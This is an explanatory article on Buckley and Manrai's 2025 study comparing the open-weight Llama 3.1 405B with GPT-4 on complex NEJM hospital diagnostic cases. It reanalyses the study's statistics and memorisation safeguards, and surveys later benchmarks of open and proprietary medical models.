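# Buckley and Manrai's comparison of Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 on complex diagnoses, and the case for open models in medicine

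## The question, the models and the hospital cases

Buckley, Crowe and colleagues found in *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 at suggesting diagnoses for difficult hospital cases. They concluded that hospitals may be able to run capable models on their own computers while keeping patient data private.

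The paper is short. It takes GPT-4's results from a 2023 study and the cases from a teaching series that predates electronic computers.

Thomas Buckley, the first author, was a doctoral student at Harvard Medical School, and Arjun Manrai, a professor of biomedical informatics there, supervised the work. Buckley told The Harvard Crimson that he became interested in the topic because of the 2023 study. Byron Crowe and Adam Rodman, physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, wrote that study with their colleague Zahir Kanjee. Crowe and Rodman also graded Llama's answers for the 2025 paper. The fifth author, Raja-Elie Abdulnour, works in lung and critical care medicine at Brigham and Women's Hospital.

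### Open-weight and proprietary models

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers it uses to compute each word of an answer. The "405B" in Llama 3.1 405B refers to its 405 billion parameters. Anyone who has a model's parameters and enough hardware can run it. Llama is called an open-weight model because Meta publishes its parameters. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's parameters but lets others use the model as a service, so GPT-4 is called a proprietary (or closed-source) model.

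A doctor who puts a case to a proprietary model sends the patient's text to computers outside the hospital. With an open-weight model, the hospital downloads the parameters and can keep the case on its own machines. In *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases*, the medical school's article about the study, Gaige adds that hospital staff can alter an open-weight model to suit local needs, while proprietary ones are generally harder to tailor. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. However, the hospital has to set up and maintain an open-weight model itself. OpenAI and Google host their own models and offer customer support, and Gaige reports that proprietary models had so far been easier to connect to electronic health records.

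Rules on data sometimes limit which kinds of model researchers can use. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) wanted to test LLMs on real records from a database of almost 300,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The database's terms of use forbid sending the records to external servers, so they could test only models they could download, which excluded GPT-4.

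Buckley and his co-authors, like most of the press coverage, call Llama "open-source", but the term fits only loosely. Software is usually called open-source when anyone can read its code and rebuild the program from it. An LLM's parameters are produced mainly from its training text, which Meta has not released. Hager and colleagues note that for the earlier Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used publicly available online data. Outsiders can therefore run and change Llama, but they can't rebuild it or check whether a particular published case and its answer were in the training text. That check matters a good deal for a test made of published cases. GPT-4 is no better in this respect, since OpenAI has disclosed even less about its training.

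### The cases and their history as a test

The cases are the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, also known as clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), which the New England Journal of Medicine publishes. Each grows out of a live conference at the hospital and follows a fixed order, which Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*. The case presentation comes first and gives the patient's history, examination findings and early test results. An expert physician, the discussant, who has typically had no part in the patient's care, then reasons from this material to a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings. The record gives the doctors' further testing and the final diagnosis only after the discussant's reasoning.

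One case in the series concerned a 76-year-old woman with lead poisoning. She had abdominal pain, constipation, weight loss and disorientation. Doctors treated her for four days for acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease, because the high level of porphyrins in her urine suggested it. The lead in her blood was more than 20 times the normal level, and the likely source was dietary supplements from her daughter in India. *Shop talk heard ’round the World* (2025), a history of the series by the hospital's Russell Museum, retells this case and several others.

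The physician Richard Cabot and the pathologist James Homer Wright began the conferences in 1910, using patients who had died so that an autopsy could confirm the diagnosis. From 1915 Cabot mailed the cases to about 800 subscribers. In October 1923 the Boston Medical and Surgical Journal, renamed the New England Journal of Medicine five years later, began publishing them. (Massachusetts General Hospital's web page *History of the MGH Case Records* gives 1924 as the start.) Surgical biopsies, and later laboratory tests and scans, largely replaced autopsies as the way to confirm the diagnosis. According to the Russell Museum, these tools had become so good by 2002 that true mysteries were scarcer, and the editor began to add cases in which the discussant knows the diagnosis and has to work out the treatment. Anyone testing diagnosis has to exclude those cases.

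Developers of diagnostic software wanted to use these cases because they are hard, they come as self-contained text, and each has a confirmed answer as well as an expert's attempt at it. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, trace this kind of testing to a 1959 paper in Science by Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted, who argued for judging medical computing systems on complex cases. Developers have since tested nearly every kind of diagnostic program on the series.

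The best-known of the early programs is INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 CPCs. Its builders had spent 15 person-years writing profiles of more than 500 diseases by hand. Each profile recorded how strongly each finding suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. The program gave a disease points for every finding it explained, and took points away for findings it left unexplained and for expected findings that were absent. INTERNIST-I did about as well as the hospital's clinicians and worse than the discussants. Miller and colleagues chose CPCs because they are difficult and detailed, but warned that nobody should use them to validate a program for clinical use.

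That warning still holds for LLMs. An editor has selected each case for its teaching value, and someone has already gathered and written up the relevant facts, which is much of the work in a real clinic. In their paper on the century of cases, Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that careless use of CPCs can overstate how well an AI system would do in real-life diagnosis.

The same paper shows how hard the cases are for people. Twenty internal medicine physicians, who could search electronically, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 24% of 302 cases and included it in their first ten suggestions in 45%. The discussants did far better, giving the right diagnosis in 86% of cases from the 2000s and 2010s. Setting aside differences in the cases and scoring, a model that lists the right answer in two thirds of cases does much better than a generalist with a search engine but much worse than a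 discussant.

### The 2023 baseline for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Three months later, JAMA published a research letter by Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*. The 2025 paper compares Llama's results with those in the letter.

Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman used seven cases from early 2023 to develop a standard prompt, which explained how the conferences run and told the model to give a differential ranked by probability. Of the 80 cases the journal published in 2021 and 2022, they dropped four that were not diagnostic puzzles and six that were too long for a single chat, which left 70. They pasted each case into a new chat, stopping just before the discussant's first response, so that GPT-4 had roughly the same information as the discussant, except for the images.

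Buckley and Manrai picked recent cases because most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and a model trained on a case and its answer may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. This was only a partial safeguard, because about the first eight months of their two-year window fall before that date.

Kanjee and Crowe scored every list separately, and Rodman settled their disagreements. The quality score they used runs from 0 to 5, with no grade of 1:

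| Score | Meaning | Example from the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | The actual diagnosis is on the list | Brain inflammation due to Behçet disease; GPT-4 put neuro-Behçet disease first |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact | Heart muscle infection with Listeria; GPT-4 put Lyme carditis first and listed other forms of myocarditis |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | A skin infection with the bacterium Erysipelothrix; GPT-4 listed infections with other bacteria |
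| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help | Inflammation linked to protein deposits in the brain's blood vessels; GPT-4 put autoimmune encephalitis first |
| 0 | Nothing close | A rare form of dermatomyositis; GPT-4 put a fungal infection, valley fever, first |

Kanjee and his co-authors had decided in advance that their main outcome would be whether GPT-4's first suggestion was correct. The first suggestion was correct in 27 of the 70 cases (39%). The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 45 cases (64%), and when it did, its average position was between second and third. The lists had nine entries on average and a mean quality score of 4.2.

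These numbers got a lot of attention, but it was less clear how much GPT-4 improved on older software. Kanjee and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation in which two conventional diagnosis programs found the answer in 58% to 68% of CPCs, compared with GPT-4's 64%. The 2022 evaluation used different cases and a cruder measure (useful or not useful), so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

The 2025 paper reports that GPT-4's first suggestion was correct in 26 of 70 cases (37%), one fewer than the 27 in the letter. Neither paper explains the difference. Someone may have reassessed a borderline suggestion and ruled it out, or miscopied the number. Both papers report 45 cases in which the correct diagnosis was anywhere on GPT-4's list. The discrepancy matters little, because Llama's first suggestion was correct in 29 of the same cases, a lead of either two or three over GPT-4.

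The letter and the 2025 paper also differ on how far the two graders of GPT-4's lists agreed beyond chance. Both report that the graders gave the same score in 46 of 70 cases, but the letter gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 and the 2025 paper gives 0.39. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The figures probably differ because one is a plain kappa and the other a weighted one, which treats near misses more leniently. Since 45 of the final scores were 5s, two graders with similar habits would agree by chance more than 40% of the time, and 66% agreement then gives a plain kappa of about 0.4. So 0.39 looks like the plain version and 0.57 like a weighted one, although the 2025 paper describes its kappas as weighted. On either figure, the two physicians quite often disagreed about how good a list was.

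### How far open models had trailed

Before Buckley and his co-authors ran their test in August 2024, there was little reason to expect a close result. Their 2025 paper cites Hager and colleagues for the statement that open models had generally done worse than proprietary ones, but Hager and colleagues' own test compared open models with doctors. On 80 real patients, each with one of four common abdominal conditions, five models built on Llama 2 were on average 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than four hospital physicians, even when the models had all the necessary information. To compare open models with proprietary ones, Hager and colleagues only quote scores that others had obtained, 58.4 for Llama 2 and 90.2 for GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam.

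*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models, GPT-4 and Claude 2* (Wu, Koo and colleagues, 2024) directly compared five open models with two proprietary ones on 858 questions about kidney medicine. GPT-4 answered 73.3% correctly, just under the 75% that human test takers need to pass, and Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 54.4%. The best open model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, answered 30.6%. Random guessing would have scored 23.8%. Of the other four open models, one scored 25.5% and three scored no higher than guessing. The test somewhat disadvantaged the open models, because Wu and colleagues ran them in compressed form and marked unclear answers as wrong, though only about 6% of answers were unclear. They suggested that the number of parameters might partly explain the results, along with the proprietary developers' access to non-public training material.

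Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as that Llama 2 model. Its size caught Buckley's attention when Meta released it in 2024. He told The Harvard Crimson that this was the first time his group had thought something "really different" might be happening in open-source models.

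## How the comparison was done and what it found

From 6 to 10 August 2024, Buckley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B the 70 cases that Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman had given GPT-4 the year before. They took GPT-4's grades from the 2023 letter rather than running it again. They also gave Llama 22 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January and July 2024. Meta had finished Llama's pretraining, the main stage at which a model learns from text, in December 2023, so its training data should not have included these cases or their answers. Llama had no internet access during the test.

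Crowe and Rodman graded Llama's 92 lists separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They used the same 0-to-5 quality score as the 2023 letter. The score doesn't depend on rank, so a list with the right answer in last place still gets a 5. For this reason, Buckley and his co-authors also counted how often the first suggestion was correct.

### How well the graders agreed

Crowe and Rodman agreed on the score for 72 of Llama's 92 lists (78%), with a kappa of 0.69. The paper's kappa for GPT-4's lists is 0.39.

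Kappa (κ) corrects for agreement by chance, which can be high. If two graders each give 70% of lists a score of 5 without reading them, about 49% of lists will get a 5 from both. The formula is κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of lists on which the graders agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. When nearly every answer deserves the same grade, pₑ is high and κ can be low even though the graders rarely differ. This happened in a study by Brodeur and colleagues, in which two physicians graded the tests that a later OpenAI model proposed for cases from the same series. The physicians agreed on 113 of 132 proposals (86%), but κ was only 0.28.

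In the linear-weighted version that Buckley and colleagues describe, scores of 5 and 4 from the two physicians count as three-quarters agreement, and scores of 5 and 0 count as no agreement.

The graders agreed better on Llama's lists, but by less than the paper's rise in kappa from 0.39 to 0.69 suggests. The 0.39 is probably a plain kappa. For Llama, 65 of the 92 final scores were 5s, so the graders would agree on a little over half the lists by chance, and a plain kappa would be roughly 0.5. The reported 0.69 makes sense only as a weighted kappa, so it is better compared with the letter's 0.57.

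### The scores

Llama came out slightly ahead on both measures.

| Cases | Measure | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 from 2021–2022 | Diagnosis on the list | 49 (70%) | 45 (64%) |
| 70 from 2021–2022 | Diagnosis ranked first | 29 (41%) | 26 (37%) |
| 22 from 2024 | Diagnosis on the list | 16 (73%) | none reported |
| 22 from 2024 | Diagnosis ranked first | 10 (45%) | none reported |

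The researchers seem to have graded GPT-4 only on the 70 older cases, which would limit the comparison between the models to those. The paper gives no GPT-4 score for any of the 22 new cases from 2024, and its agreement figures cover 92 lists from Llama but only 70 from GPT-4. Gaige's article for the medical school is misleading in saying that the researchers compared the models on 92 cases. The caption of the paper's bar chart also names both models for both sets of cases.

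Gaige also writes that Llama made a correct diagnosis in 70% of cases. This is generous, because the figure counts every case in which the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on Llama's list. Llama's first suggestion was wrong in 41 of the study's 70 cases.

### Two cases on which the models differed

Buckley and colleagues print both models' lists for two cases. In the first, the patient had Langerhans cell histiocytosis, a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up and damage organs, in this case the lung and liver. Llama ranked it first and got a 5. Its list also included Erdheim-Chester disease and Rosai-Dorfman disease, two other rare disorders of related cells. GPT-4 got a 0. Seven of its nine suggestions were conditions involving eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, and the other two were parasitic and fungal infections.

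The patient in the second case had neurosyphilis, a syphilis infection of the nervous system. Both models' first suggestion was Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease of the eyes and ears. Llama did not include syphilis among its ten suggestions and scored 2. GPT-4 listed syphilis tenth of twelve and scored 5.

GPT-4 only narrowly succeeded in the second case. It listed syphilis tenth, which was still useful because a doctor who read to the end of the list might well have ordered a cheap blood test for it. But a shorter list would have missed it, and a stricter grader might have given "syphilis" a 4 because the diagnosis was neurosyphilis. The paper does not report the average length of Llama's lists, although a longer list is more likely to include the answer.

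### How much a gap of four cases can show

Buckley and colleagues tested the gap between 49 and 45 with McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same cases. It uses only the discordant cases, which one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each discordant case would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of discordant cases favouring Llama and c is the number favouring GPT-4.

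The authors report the result, P = .35, but not b and c. What follows is a reconstruction from the P value. Llama led by four cases, so b − c = 4 and χ² = 16 / (b + c). With 18 discordant cases, χ² is 0.89 and P is .35, as reported. With 16 cases P would be .32, and with 20 it would be .37. So 11 cases probably favoured Llama and 7 favoured GPT-4:

| Reconstructed counts | GPT-4 listed the diagnosis | GPT-4 missed it |
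| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama listed the diagnosis | 38 | 11 |
| Llama missed it | 7 | 14 |

(Some versions of the test include a correction for small numbers. None of the usual ones gives .35 for a lead of four. The nearest is .34, for a split of 7 to 3.)

Someone who tosses a fair coin 18 times will get a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 48% of the time, so the result is no reason to think that Llama is better than GPT-4. (The χ² formula gives a lower figure because it is an approximation.)

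The study is also too small to show that the models are equal. Llama's lead is 5.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from reconstructed counts, runs from about 6 points in GPT-4's favor to 17.5 in Llama's. If the true gap were 5.7 points, a study of 70 cases would have only about a 15% chance of finding it significant. Raising that chance to 80% would require roughly 615 cases. The journal published 143 diagnostic cases between January 2021 and September 2024, so at that rate it would take about 16 years to publish 615.

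Seventy cases are enough to detect a large gap, of about 17 points or more. Brodeur and colleagues found a large gap when they ran OpenAI's o1-preview on the same 70 cases. Its lists included the exact diagnosis or something very close in 88.6% of cases, against 72.9% for GPT-4 (P = .015).

Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that their study had limited statistical power but write that Llama performed "on par" with GPT-4. To support a claim like that, researchers usually decide in advance how large a deficit they would tolerate, then check that the confidence interval excludes it. Llama would have passed with a tolerance of 10 points but not with one of 5. Wu and colleagues had found the best open model more than 40 points behind GPT-4 on kidney questions, and these results do rule out a deficit close to that size, as long as the two sets of grades are comparable.

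The paper gives no P value for first suggestions, but a lead of three cases can't reach significance on this test. Even if only three cases had been discordant and Llama had been right in all three, P would be .08.

### Whether Llama had seen the cases before

The models could have memorised some of the published cases and their answers during training. Llama's pretraining ended a year after the journal published the last of the 70 cases, so any of them could have been in its training text. Most of GPT-4's training data predates most of the cases. If memorisation helped either model, it probably helped Llama more, and four recalled answers would account for Llama's whole lead.

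Buckley and colleagues name possible memorisation as their first limitation, since developers do not publish the details of their training data. They reply that Llama did about as well on the 22 cases from after its pretraining (73%) as on the older ones (70%). This is the right check, and the result is mildly reassuring, but 22 cases are too few to settle much. The 95% interval for 16 out of 22 runs from about 52% to 87%, and the interval for the difference between the new and old cases runs from about −19 to +24 points. Memorisation could therefore have added a good deal to Llama's score on the older cases without showing up in this comparison. The 2024 cases may also have been a little easier or harder than the earlier ones.

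A GPT-4 score on the new cases would have improved the comparison more than anything else. The 2023 version of GPT-4 could hardly have been trained on those cases either, so the two models would have been tested on equal terms.

Later work by the same group has the same difficulty. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff, which were 79.8% and 73.5% (P = .59). They concluded there was no evidence of a significant difference, but there were again too few cases to rule one out. Another of their experiments had a better safeguard against memorisation. It used six cases that researchers have deliberately never released to the public, taken from an older study of diagnostic software. A model can't have memorised those, but it is hard to tell two good models apart with only six cases.

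### Grades from two different studies

Earlier results used as a baseline for new ones are called a historical control, the term Brodeur and colleagues use for these same GPT-4 grades. The risk is that something other than the model changed between the studies. Buckley and his co-authors at least kept the cases the same. *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (Chan, Xu and Lv, 2025), a similar study of another open model, also used published GPT-4 results, but its 100 cases ran from August 2022 to January 2025, so most of them differed from GPT-4's.

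That matters because GPT-4's score varies a lot from study to study. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, ran GPT-4 on 75 consecutive cases from the Massachusetts General series. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 22% of them, compared with 37% in the 2025 paper. This 15-point difference is much larger than the difference between GPT-4 and Llama.

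One of the two graders changed. Rodman replaced Kanjee, so only Crowe scored both models' lists from the start. A slightly more lenient pair could easily have moved the result by a few cases. Brodeur and colleagues report that 72.9% of GPT-4's lists scored 4 or 5, which is 51 cases. Of those, 45 scored 5 and six scored 4. If the 2024 graders had raised four of those six to a 5, Llama's lead would have disappeared, but they might equally have lowered some of the 45.

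*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used the same quality score and the same series of cases, but avoided this problem by having one specialist in the relevant field grade all five lists for a case, from doctors and from an AI system. A strict specialist was therefore strict with every list for that case. But with only one grader per case, nobody can measure agreement between graders.

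Buckley and colleagues do not mention blinding, which would have meant hiding from the graders which model wrote each list. Crowe and Rodman very likely knew, since GPT-4's lists had already been graded and only Llama's were left. It is unclear whether this made them kinder or harsher. Brodeur and colleagues later showed that blinding is feasible, in a study of real emergency patients. They used a program to rewrite all the lists, from both doctors and models, in one format with at most five diagnoses. When that study's two graders were asked whether a doctor or a model had written a list, each answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

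The paper does not discuss the change of graders or blinding among its limitations. Either could account for a gap of four cases but is unlikely to hide a 40-point deficit.

### Complete write-ups as the only task

Buckley and Manrai acknowledge that they tested a single task, in which the model gets "a highly informative summary" of the case, and they call for tests on material from clinical settings, including electronic health records. Their later paper with colleagues on the century of cases gives an idea of how much the summary helps. They split case presentations into the successive events of the patient's illness and asked two OpenAI models for a differential after each. After the first event, the newer model, o3, listed the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. By the fifth, o3 had gained 29 percentage points and GPT-4o 15.

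Even normal findings in a write-up are informative, because a doctor had to think to look for them. When the researchers removed those findings, the models' first suggestions were correct about 4 to 5 percentage points less often.

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes Massachusetts General, reported a similar pattern in a 2026 study of 21 LLMs. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, but the models consistently did badly at earlier steps, such as listing the possible diagnoses.

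The gap between two models can change with the task. In the event-by-event test, o3 and GPT-4o were 3 points apart after the first event and about 17 after the fifth. A near-tie on complete cases is therefore weak evidence of a near-tie at a patient's first visit, when the doctor has little information. The event-by-event test and Brodeur and colleagues' test on emergency patients covered only OpenAI's models, so neither shows how Llama would do at a first visit.

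## How open and proprietary models have compared since

The version of GPT-4 that Buckley and colleagues compared with Llama was more than a year old when they tested Llama in August 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024, six months before the paper came out. Google had already passed GPT-4 on cases from the same series. Wizwand's *Advanced Text Reasoning on NEJM CPC*, an online table of benchmark results, lists a top-10 accuracy (the share of cases with the right diagnosis among the first ten suggestions) of 72.3% for Google's Med-Gemini in April 2024, and 50% for the best method using GPT-4. An open model that matched GPT-4 in August 2024 had therefore not necessarily caught up with the best proprietary models.

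### OpenAI's next model on the same cases

Manrai, Buckley and Rodman also worked on a study of o1-preview. The study first appeared in December 2024 with "superhuman" in its title, and *Science* published it in April 2026 without that word. In the published version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases from 2021 to 2024 and ranked it first in 52%.

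Llama's figures on its 92 cases were 71% and 42%. The two sets of cases overlap heavily, and Rodman was one of the two graders in both studies. However, a difference of 8 points between samples of this size has a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +19 points, so o1-preview was probably better than Llama, but these numbers aren't enough to establish that.

o1-preview has a clearer lead over GPT-4. On the 70 cases from the 2023 letter, it did better than GPT-4 on 17, worse on 5 and equally well on 48.

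### A larger test with one grader for every model

The group's paper on the century of cases, which it has since revised and retitled *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, introduced a much larger test called CPC-Bench. In its main diagnostic task, a model reads the case presentation from each of 377 cases published between January 2015 and February 2025, and returns a ranked list of ten diagnoses. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gives these results:

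| Model | Type | Top-10 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | Proprietary | 84% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 78% |
| Anthropic Claude 4 Sonnet | Proprietary | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 58% (95% interval 53% to 63%) |

Llama missed about 98 more cases than o3. This is much better evidence than a lead of four cases in 70, and it doesn't rely on a historical control, because all the models had the same cases and the same grader.

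Another LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, graded the lists by checking whether each included the published final diagnosis and at what rank. Buckley and colleagues also ran it on 1,467 lists that physicians had graded for earlier studies, and its grades matched theirs 86% of the time. Disagreement on one list in seven is enough to move a model's score by several points, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The order of the models is more certain, because grading errors could produce a 26-point gap only if the grader scored Llama much too low and o3 much too high. A grader from OpenAI might conceivably favour OpenAI's models, but matching a list to a known answer leaves little room for that.

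Llama's 58% here doesn't contradict the 70% in the earlier study. The cases here are different, and most predate 2021. Physicians graded the earlier lists, and they may accept a loosely worded answer that GPT-4.1 rejects, or the reverse. CPC-Bench also cuts every list off at ten diagnoses, while the 2023 prompt set no limit and GPT-4 once scored a 5 with a list of twelve. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since the 95% interval for 49 out of 70 runs from about 58% to 80%.

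The fairest way to check whether Llama was "on par" with GPT-4 would be to compare their scores on these 377 cases, but the paper's main text doesn't give a score for GPT-4. It reports results for GPT-4o, a later version, only on partial cases. The nearest substitute is Wizwand's 50% for GPT-4, which is weak evidence because it comes from a different test on the same series. Still, it is consistent with the view that Llama was about as good as GPT-4 and that both were well behind the proprietary models of 2025.

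Part of the 26-point gap comes from the difference in the models' ages. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the three proprietary models came out in 2025. Measuring how far open models trail at any given time requires looking at newer open models.

### Newer open models

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first open-weight reasoning model to get wide attention. In the 100 hospital cases that Chan and colleagues gave it, R1's main diagnosis was correct in 35%, compared with 39% for GPT-4 in the 2023 letter (P = .63). R1's lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in only 48% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4 (P = .036), even though they were longer, averaging 12 entries instead of 9. The paper's title calls the models "comparable", which fits the main diagnosis, the quality scores (4.2 for both) and the average rank of the correct diagnosis when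 it was listed, but not how often it was listed.

R1 scored 22 points below Llama's 70%, but the difference more likely comes from the cases and the graders than from the models, since R1 is newer and its developers designed it for reasoning. Chan and his co-authors, who work in a plastic surgery department in Shanghai, did the grading themselves, and the two main graders agreed on 72 of the 100 lists.

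Their safeguard against memorisation is also poor. They rely on R1's output for the claim that its training data ends in July 2024 and contains no subscription journals, but models' output about their own training is often wrong. Most of the 100 cases predate July 2024, and if R1 was trained on some of them, its accuracy on new cases would be even lower than 48%.

A more recent comparison covers models small enough for a hospital, or even a single doctor, to run. Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, tested three open-weight families, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI itself publishes. The smaller gpt-oss model fits on one consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger needs 80. The other two families were Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The main test used 207 case reports from Eurorad,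 an online library of radiology cases:

| Model | Type | Correct diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Proprietary | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 86.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Proprietary | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Open-weight | 84.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 81.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 80.7% |

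Gemma 4 31B has about a thirteenth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, yet it got only 6 fewer cases right than GPT-5.1 and 11 fewer than Gemini. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 35B to 87.9% and gpt-oss-20b to 86.5%. The test's 207 cases are too few to distinguish 87.9% from GPT-5.1's 89.4%.

In the same paper's second test, of 130 multiple-choice questions about eye disease, the leading models were even closer. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 79.2%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.1, each one question behind the model before it.

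These tests are much easier than the hospital cases, which probably makes the models look more alike. In the Eurorad test, the model reads a description of what the scans show and picks the diagnosis from a list that includes the right answer, whereas much of the difficulty of a CPC is thinking of the disease at all. However, Munim and colleagues chose only cases released after the models' training data ended, which is a better safeguard than most of these studies have.

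The current gap between open and proprietary models depends a lot on the task. The best small open models are within a few points of proprietary models from late 2025 and early 2026 at picking a diagnosis from a list. For producing the list itself, the best evidence is still CPC-Bench, where an open model from 2024 was 11 to 26 points behind. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 would very likely do better there than Llama 3.1 did, but the Eurorad results can't show by how much. OpenAI has also since replaced the GPT-5 series with GPT-6.

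### From complete cases to the start of a case

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used the same hospital cases to test how well models gather the facts for themselves. They turned 304 CPCs into exercises that each start with two or three sentences about the patient. The tested model can ask questions, order tests, or give one final diagnosis. A second model has the full case and reveals only what the tested model asks for. If the tested model orders a test that the real patient never had, the second model generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was off track. A third model grades the diagnosis.

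Two of the 15 models in the study were open, Llama 4 Maverick (a successor to Llama 3.1) and DeepSeek-R1. The text gives no separate accuracy for either, but both did worse than o3, which scored highest at 78.6%. GPT-4o scored 49.3%. Nori and colleagues explain that the weaker models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one. This is a reason to expect larger gaps between models when they have to gather the information themselves.

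The researchers also built a program called MAI-DxO, which makes one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of hypotheses and another who argues against the leading one. The program raised the models' accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and the weaker models tended to gain most. Both open models improved significantly. A hospital could therefore use such software to make up some of an open model's deficit, though o3 also improved, to as much as 85.5%.

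Science published a later version of the study in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 83% accuracy for MAI-DxO on the hospital cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. Physicians in the 2025 version could not look anything up and scored 20%. Neither comparison includes the specialists who would normally handle such cases or separates open models from proprietary ones.

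The Mass General Brigham study of 21 models seems to show models doing much worse early in a case. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They asked each model a series of questions about each case, on the differential diagnosis (the list of possible diagnoses), the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. They gave the model the information for the next step even if its last answer was wrong. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

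Most of that number comes from the scoring. The questions ask the model to select every answer that applies. A medical student matched the model's answer to the options, and the answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that named four of five plausible diseases therefore failed. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would fail about 80% of the questions (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80).

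The study's other figures show that the models did much better than this on differentials. Rao and colleagues report overall accuracies of 81% to 90%. They also combine each model's accuracy on the five types of question into an index from 0 to 1, by plotting the five accuracies as the corners of a pentagon and dividing its area by the largest possible area. A model with 20% on differentials and perfect scores on everything else would get 0.68. The best model, xAI's Grok 4, got 0.78, which requires an accuracy of at least 45% on differentials. The accuracy figures must therefore give credit for partly correct answers.

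Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, says that every model "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis" more than 80% of the time. This is misleading, since a list with one omission may still be appropriate. Many of these failures could have been successes in the 2025 Llama study, which only required the list to include the actual diagnosis.

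After adjustment for other factors, the models were about 21 percentage points less accurate on differential diagnoses than on final diagnoses. But the researchers had left optional reasoning settings off, which probably held back some of the newer models.

Brodeur and colleagues, who used real patients and more lenient scoring, found a smaller drop in accuracy when less information was available. They tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 people who came to the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. At triage, when staff knew least, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or something very close for 67.1% of patients. By the time of admission to a ward or intensive care, this had risen to 81.6%. The two attending physicians did so for 55.3% and 50.0% of patients at triage, and they improved more than o1 as information came in.

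Rodman, a senior author of that study, told Narang that the models' diagnostic performance "holds with real clinical data" (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026). He added that they are good at combining information a physician has selected, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but not at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient or calling other people.

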